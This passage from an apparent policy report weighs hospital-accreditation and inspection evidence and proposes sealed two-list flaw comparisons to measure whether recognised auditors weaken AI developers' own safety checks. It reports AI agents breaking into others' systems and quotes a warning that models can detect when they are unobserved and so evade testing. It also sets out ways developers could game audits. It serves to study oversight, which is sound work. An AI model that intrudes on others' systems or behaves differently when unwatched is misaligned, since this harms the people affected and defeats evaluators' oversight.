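Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings were statistically significant by the researchers' own standards. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission also did no better on deaths or readmissions than those with less famous accreditors. Lam and colleagues concluded that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality, which is a little stronger than their data support. The gap in deaths among medical patients had a p-value of 0.03 and missed only the stricter threshold they had set because they were testing several outcomes. If the gap were real, it would mean four fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, which is more than the difference during inspection weeks.

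The hospitals in the two groups were also very different. In *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, a column for surgeons, Pellegrini (2019) objected that 93 percent of the state-inspected hospitals had fewer than 100 beds. The researchers adjusted for size, location and teaching status, but this is unreliable when one group contains hardly any large hospitals. Pellegrini also argued that researchers should judge accreditation by the outcomes it is designed to improve. This is fair to the accreditors, but a patient who chooses an accredited hospital probably hopes for better care in general.

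The small differences may have a simpler explanation. AHRQ PSNet's *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (2018), a note from the federal agency for healthcare research, raises the possibility that state inspections and private accreditation have become alike. If so, accreditation adds little because hospitals without it face much the same scrutiny. The result does not show that this scrutiny is useless, or that a state could safely abolish both kinds of inspection.

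Reviews of hospital accreditation are more favourable, but the research varies in quality. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (Hussein, Pavlova and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 76 studies from 22 countries. Only one was a randomised trial, and 21 covered a single hospital. Among the sounder studies, 18 of 26 found that accreditation improved performance measures, such as compliance with hand hygiene, and none found that it made them worse. The findings on deaths and infections conflicted. At least one of the reviewers also worked for Saudi Arabia's hospital accreditor.

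The contrast between performance measures and deaths suggests that hospitals respond most to what accreditors look at. *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011) compared American hospitals on 16 performance measures in 2004 and 2008 and found that accredited hospitals did better. Most of the team worked for the Joint Commission, an accreditor that used some of the measures itself. An AI developer could likewise improve on every test its auditor uses without becoming much less likely to release a dangerous model.

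The review by Hussein and colleagues also contains rare evidence about effort. In four studies, accreditation was associated with more stress among hospital staff, and one of these found more anxiety and depression among nurses while they prepared for it. Staff were evidently doing extra work, but nobody recorded whether they were looking for dangers to patients or filling in forms, so the studies don't show whether hospitals did more checks of their own.

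Newer research has not settled the matter. In South Korea, 30-day mortality among heart attack and stroke patients was lower after their hospitals gained accreditation than before, according to *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases*. Comparing each hospital with its own past removes the advantage of hospitals that were always good, but general progress in treating these diseases might have reduced deaths anyway.

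In Mexico, where researchers used comparison hospitals, accreditation brought no significant overall improvement, and deaths in hospital may have risen. Accredited hospitals might have begun to receive sicker patients, but *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* reports that deaths from heart attacks also rose, and heart attack patients are seriously ill at any hospital. The two countries' schemes differ in many ways, so neither result alone shows the true effect of accreditation.

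### Why the results differ

The table below separates the effect of an outside check from the effect of an official title. It leaves out the certified workplaces, where both are present.

| Measured | Effect of an outside check | Effect of an official title |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Less checking when people share a task and expect no individual feedback; the same or slightly more by a first checker whose work others will see | Not measured directly; calling a colleague experienced did not change how many defects people found |
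| Disclosure | More misreporting of weak controls at companies with no outside opinion | No evidence |
| Outcomes | Slightly fewer deaths in inspection weeks; probably somewhat fewer workplace injuries | Little or no difference in deaths between accredited and state-inspected hospitals |

The evidence that people reduce their effort comes from people who did the same task as somebody else. A person watching a screen with a partner, for example, can leave some of the watching to the partner. Hospital and workplace inspectors do not take over the organisation's work, so a factory manager cannot leave the saw guards to an inspector who might come next year. This fits the earlier argument that an AI auditor crowds out a developer's own checks mainly where the auditor repeats the developer's tests.

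It also matters whether anybody notices poor work and penalises it. People in the shared-monitoring experiment stopped slackening when they expected feedback on their own performance. OSHA's inspections can lead to fines, and Li and Singleton found that workplaces just above the cutoff were 15 percentage points more likely to receive a penalty. In Gujarat, plants cut their pollution after auditors began to report it more honestly to a regulator that could punish them. An accreditor that almost never withdraws accreditation gives an organisation much less reason to improve, even if its written standards are strict.

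A heavy workload probably makes checkers slacken more. The second checkers in the simulated chemical plant had other jobs to do, and they slackened much more than those who only had to search images. Cymek cautions that the experiments differed in other ways too. But a safety team with three models to test before the end of the month is more like the busy group, and its managers will be tempted to skip any test they expect the auditor to repeat.

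How long the improvement lasts seems to depend on what the organisation changes. Hospital staff were apparently more alert for a week and then went back to normal, while inspected workplaces had fewer injuries for years, possibly because they had installed equipment that stayed in place. Likewise, an AI developer that adds a missing monitor after an audit should keep the benefit for as long as the monitor works. If the audit only makes engineers read test results more carefully, the benefit may end when the auditor leaves. For checks that depend on attention, embedded evaluators or frequent surprise visits should therefore do more good than one scheduled audit a year.

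## What is known about AI developers and how to measure a change

No officially recognised auditor has yet examined a frontier developer under any of the American schemes. Under California's executive order, the state's criteria for IVOs are not due until May 2027. The compulsory testing that Governor Newsom presented on 18 November is still only a recommendation, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. Illinois's audits start in 2028 and do not require a licensed auditor. They are the first that any state has required of large frontier developers, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. There is therefore no direct evidence on whether recognising auditors leads AI developers to check their own work more or less.

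Outsiders without official status have worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues note that METR's test at Anthropic and the investigation at OpenAI of the Hugging Face break-in involved few evaluators, were short and covered a narrow range of activity. OpenAI widened its internal monitoring after an outside review in 2026, which is the opposite of outside review crowding out a developer's own checks. But this is one company's response in a year when its agents had broken into other people's systems, and the company might have made the change anyway. The reviewers were also unlicensed, so we cannot tell from this case what a licence would add.

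### What developers disclose

California's SB 53 produces the fullest official record of developers' safety work. Since January 2026, large frontier developers have had to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Every three months they send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

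In November, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published a guide to carrying out SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law is meant to generate evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies verify their claims. Verification is unfinished because, according to the guide, California still has to strengthen its supply of evaluators and make sure it hears enough about serious incidents.

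These disclosures are about risk, and a developer could make all of them without revealing how much checking it did. A quarterly summary could report that hacking tests found no serious danger whether the team made 500 attempts or 50. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no outsider can check. It considers the incentive to mislead weak, because regulators could later compare the written record with what happened. That reasoning holds for false statements, but a developer could quietly halve its testing without making any.

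Safety frameworks are easier to follow over time because they are public. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced individual commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 230 (75 percent) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. For example, Google DeepMind had set one threshold at the point where AI research sped up substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020 to 2024 rates. The new version replaces those years with "historical rates" and drops the figure.

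The 75 percent figure leaves out 173 commitments that developers added. If every addition counts as an improvement, slightly under half of all the changes made the frameworks weaker. Language models also did much of the coding, and no other person coded the documents independently. Still, the pattern began before any state had recognised an auditor, so if frameworks continue to weaken, a researcher who only compared 2026 with 2029 could wrongly blame auditors. A weaker promise also does not prove that a company tests less, since the company may still run a test that it dropped from the document.

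Developers usually also publish a *system card* with a new model. This report on the model's abilities and risks can describe internal and outside tests together. NPR reports that these cards can give little detail on how testers reached their results. SecureBio had only four days to test OpenAI's Astra model. If a tester with so little time finds nothing new, the developer's team may have been thorough, or the tester may have run out of time. Brundage and colleagues add that public information rarely reveals the exact test conditions or whether anyone softened or withheld bad findings. System cards would be much more useful for studying developers' own checks if they listed the flaws outsiders found and marked those the developer's team already knew about.

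### Audits of hiring software and online platforms

New York City has some experience with compulsory AI audits, having required them for hiring software since July 2023. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor calculate how often it selects people of each race and gender. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If the software selects 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the women's *impact ratio* is 0.6. *Null Compliance* (2024) observes that this calculation measures only one kind of bias against a few groups.

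The law doesn't require an employer to do anything about a low ratio. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), which reports that only nineteen audits appeared in the first six months. That number is hard to interpret because an employer that published nothing may have broken the law, or may have concluded that the law doesn't apply because its software only assists a human recruiter.

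The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17. The city had received two complaints in two years. It has since promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

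These findings concern whether employers complied, not whether they tested their software more or less than before. They still point to two risks for studies of AI developers. If companies can decide whether a law covers them, researchers may see only the careful ones. A single set of official checks can also miss nearly all noncompliance, which was discovered here only because the Comptroller repeated the checks.

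The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance. These repeated audits are of limited use for measuring how licensing auditors affects companies' own checks. The auditors do not need a special EU licence, so the audits cannot show the effect of one. Every platform above the threshold must be audited, so there is no unaudited platform of similar size for comparison. A platform whose audit opinion improves from one year to the next may have started to check itself more carefully, or may have learned what its auditor likes to see.

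### Comparing two lists of flaws

Measuring whether a developer's own checks have weakened takes more than counting the flaws its team finds. If the team found 40 flaws last year and 28 this year, it may have searched less, or the new model may be safer.

A better measure compares two separate searches, as suggested earlier for a pair of auditors applying for recognition. The developer freezes a copy of the model and the software around it. The developer's team and an outside auditor search for flaws without seeing each other's results, and each submits a sealed list. Referees then open the lists and identify which flaws appear on both.

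Suppose the auditor finds 30 flaws, and 20 of them are also on the team's list. The team's estimated detection rate is 20/30, or about 67 percent. The auditor's list serves as a sample of all the flaws, so a team that found two thirds of the sample probably found about two thirds of the rest. A year later the auditor finds 35 flaws in a new model, and the team had found 14 of them, so its estimated rate has fallen to 14/35, or 40 percent.

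The same lists give an estimate of the auditor's rate and of the total number of flaws. If *T* is the number the team found, *A* the number the auditor found and *B* the number both found, then

team's rate = *B*/*A*, auditor's rate = *B*/*T*, total flaws ≈ *T* × *A*/*B*

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Team's list (*T*) | 40 | 28 |
| Auditor's list (*A*) | 30 | 35 |
| On both lists (*B*) | 20 | 14 |
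| Team's detection rate | 67% | 40% |
| Auditor's detection rate | 50% | 50% |
| Estimated total flaws | 60 | 70 |
| Estimated flaws that both missed | 10 | 21 |

In this example, the new model is slightly worse and the auditor is as good as before, but the team finds a much smaller share of the flaws. The number of flaws that both the team and the auditor missed has doubled.

Lists of this length leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95 percent confidence interval for the team's rate runs from about 49 to 81 percent in the first year and from 26 to 56 percent in the second. If the true rate had not changed, a difference at least this large would occur by chance slightly less than 5 percent of the time. One developer's result is therefore suggestive at best, and a fall from 67 to 55 percent would be very weak evidence of a change.

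### When the two searches are not independent

The calculation assumes that the team is as likely to find a flaw that the auditor found as one that the auditor missed. This is rarely true, because some flaws are easy for both to find. Suppose a system has 30 easy flaws and 30 hard ones. The team finds 90 percent of the easy flaws and 20 percent of the hard ones in both years. The auditor finds 80 percent of the easy flaws in both years, but a new method raises its success on the hard ones from 10 percent in the first year to 50 percent in the second. The table gives the average results.

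| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | All flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the system | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Team finds, both years | 27 | 6 | 33 |
| Auditor finds, first year | 24 | 3 | 27 |
| Both find, first year | 21.6 | 0.6 | 22.2 |
| Auditor finds, second year | 24 | 15 | 39 |
| Both find, second year | 21.6 | 3 | 24.6 |

The team actually finds 33 of the 60 flaws, or 55 percent. The estimate from the lists is 82 percent in the first year (22.2/27) and 63 percent in the second (24.6/39). Both estimates are too high, and the second is 19 points lower than the first even though the team has not changed. A researcher could easily mistake the auditor's progress for crowding out.

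The best protection is to calculate the rate separately for each kind of flaw. In the example, the team's rate stays at 90 percent for easy flaws and 20 percent for hard ones. But the auditor's first list has only three hard flaws, too few to estimate the rate for hard flaws reliably. The auditor should therefore also repeat its old tests each year before adding new ones, and use only the old tests for the yearly comparison.

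Dependence can also make a team look worse than it is. If the auditor is a biologist with classified knowledge, most of the flaws on the auditor's list may be ones that the developer's staff could not have found. Planting a known number of flaws would help to check the estimate, and examiners could also use planted flaws to test auditors.

Neither list will include a flaw that the model hides from both searchers. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warned in a statement quoted by NPR that models are becoming so aware of their situation that evaluators are losing the ability to test them in situations where the models believe nobody is watching or controlling them. The two-list rate measures how well a team finds the flaws that a good outsider can find, not the share of all dangers that the team has caught.

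Referees also have to decide what counts as one flaw, since three wordings that get past a filter could be three flaws or one. Zhu had the same problem counting changes to safety frameworks. Readers could not fully identify 64 percent of the changed commitments from the developer's own account, but the figure fell to 49 percent when Zhu counted whole sections instead. The referees should write their matching rules before the first year and match the lists without knowing which year each comes from.

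### How a developer could game the measure

A developer could raise its score without improving its ordinary work, most simply by searching hard only when it is being measured. Referees could prevent this by having the team seal a list of what it found before every release, then choosing by lottery which releases to measure. The team would not know whether a release would be measured until its own search was over.

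The developer could also raise its score by leaving easy flaws in place. Suppose the team knows of 10 flaws that any auditor would find and does not fix them before freezing the model. Both lists grow by 10, and the team's rate rises from 14/35 (40 percent) to 24/45 (53 percent), even though the product is worse. Referees should leave out flaws that the team knew about long before the freeze and had ample time to fix.

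A third trick is to pad the list with vague suspicions. A thousand of them will match nearly everything the auditor finds, so a flaw should count only if the list gives steps that let somebody else reproduce it. The developer might also steer the auditor towards systems that its own staff have just searched thoroughly. If the company opens only two of its five internal tools to the auditor, the score applies only to those two.

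The sealed lists at least make it harder for the auditor to flatter a client, because the auditor doesn't know which flaws the team missed and so can't selectively leave them out.

These temptations are stronger if a low score leads to a fine or bad publicity. For the first few years, it would be better to use the measure only for research and to publish results for groups of developers. Officials would still need to hear about dangerous flaws immediately. The public would not learn which company's checks had declined, but an accurate average is more useful than individual scores that every company has learned to inflate.

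### A before-and-after study

Even a real fall from 67 to 40 percent would not show that official recognition caused it. The company may have lost its best testers to a rival, or brought its launch forward. Researchers need developers without a recognised auditor for comparison. Suppose the average rate falls from 67 to 40 percent at audited developers and from 65 to 50 percent at the others. The estimated effect of the audit is then 12 points, which is the 27-point fall in the audited group minus the 15-point fall in the other group.

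The two-list measurement complicates the comparison because outsiders must also search for flaws at the unaudited developers to produce the second list, and that search is itself an outside check. One solution is to use a separate measurement team at every developer, perhaps from CAISI or Britain's AISI, and to withhold its findings from the companies until the study ends, except for urgent dangers. At the earlier rough price of $300,000 to $600,000 for a limited audit, measuring eight developers twice would cost about $5 million to $10 million. Brundage and colleagues propose that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for independent analysis of audit quality, and this study would be a natural use of that money.

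The design so far measures the combined effect of the audit and the auditor's official title. Researchers could separate the two by following developers who keep the same auditor before and after it gains a title. California's voluntary designation may create such cases. If an auditor has worked with a developer since 2026 and becomes an IVO in 2028, researchers can compare the developer's own checks before and after the designation. They should also record any change in the auditor's methods or access, because an auditor preparing an application may improve both.

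The small number of developers limits a study more than money does. In a *permutation test*, researchers list every way they could have labelled half of the developers "audited", then calculate the share of labellings that would produce a difference at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value, and by convention a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 5 percent. Few developers allow few labellings, and the actual labelling always counts towards the share, so the p-value may be unable to fall below 5 percent.

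There are 70 ways to label four of eight developers as audited. If all four audited developers had larger falls than all four of the others, the clearest result possible, only that labelling and its reverse would be so extreme, so the two-sided p-value would be 2/70, or 2.9 percent. With six developers, three of them audited, there are only 20 labellings. The smallest possible p-value is then 2/20, or 10 percent, so this test could not give a significant result at the 5 percent level, however large the effect.

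| Developers | Audited | Possible labellings | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 20 | 10% |
| 7 | 3 | 35 | 5.7% |
| 8 | 4 | 70 | 2.9% |
| 10 | 5 | 252 | 0.8% |
| 12 | 6 | 924 | 0.2% |

In a study of eight developers, a single exception can make the result miss the significance threshold. If the researchers rank the developers by the size of their fall, and one unaudited developer ranks just above the last audited one, the p-value doubles to 4/70, or 5.7 percent. A result that misses the threshold would therefore not show that recognition is harmless. Zhu had the same problem when comparing eight framework revisions, three with narrative explanations and five with itemised ones. With only 56 possible labellings, a gap of eight points in how much change readers could not fully identify gave a p-value of 13 percent.

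Measuring each developer more often would make its rate more precise, but it would not add developers. A permutation test also would not correct for companies that volunteer for audits because they are already careful. A legislature could solve that problem by phasing in a compulsory audit. If a lottery chose four of eight developers to start in 2028 and the rest started in 2029, the later group would be a fair comparison for a year. The FRONTIER Act instead requires all the largest developers to retain an IVO starting on the same day.

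Researchers could learn more from a small number of companies by randomly choosing which risk areas to audit at each one. For example, the auditor might examine hacking and biology at one developer but not deception or theft of the model, and the company would know which two areas were chosen. There are six ways to choose two areas out of four, so eight developers allow 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, possible draws. However, a manager may move testers from the audited areas to the unaudited ones. The study would then find a large gap between the areas even if the company did as much checking as before. Researchers would need the total hours spent on checking to tell whether the company had reduced it or only moved it.

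### Records to collect before the schemes start

A before-and-after study needs a "before", and the chance to record one without recognised auditors may end in 2027. Developers could start keeping these records now and give them to a government institute in confidence:

- the staff hours and computing power that they spend on their own safety tests each quarter, by risk area;
- the number of attempts in each planned test, and the number of days between the end of training and release;
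- a dated list of the flaws found, with who found each one, how serious it was and when the company fixed it;
- every version of the safety framework, with a list of each commitment that changed and in which direction;
- the days and access that each outside tester received, and any findings that were new to the company;
- every incident and near miss, including who discovered it;
- the number of safety staff who leave, and how many of them go to audit firms;
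- before each audit, the managers' own guess at the share of remaining flaws that the auditor will catch.

The last item is easy to measure and would test a central assumption of the earlier model. If managers' guesses about how much an auditor catches jump when it gains a licence, but it catches no more than before, the licence has made them overconfident. If their guesses don't change, recognition probably isn't affecting their budgets by raising their confidence in the auditor.

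Existing rules would supply only part of the list. The quarterly summaries under SB 53 could include a few lines on hours and attempts if the companies agreed. Evaluators who follow the voluntary standard AEF-1 already disclose their testing conditions and conflicts of interest. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a registered auditor's reports will have to describe the limits of the audit and whether the developer followed its internal safety standards. Those reports will be useful, but they cannot cover the years before registration.

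Some of the public record is already gone. Zhu found that developers had replaced nine files while keeping the same address or version label. Anthropic has a changelog for four versions of its compliance framework but has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so outsiders can't check the changelog against them. An archive that saves a dated copy of every framework and system card would cost very little.

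The definition of a reportable incident can also change. Newsom's order asked for advice on widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include more cases in which developers lose control of a model, and the November recommendations would expand incident reporting. That is probably good policy, but the number of reported incidents would rise as soon as the new definition took effect, possibly in the same year as the first designated auditors began work. The state should record whether each incident would have met the old definition, so that researchers can count the same kind of event before and after the change.
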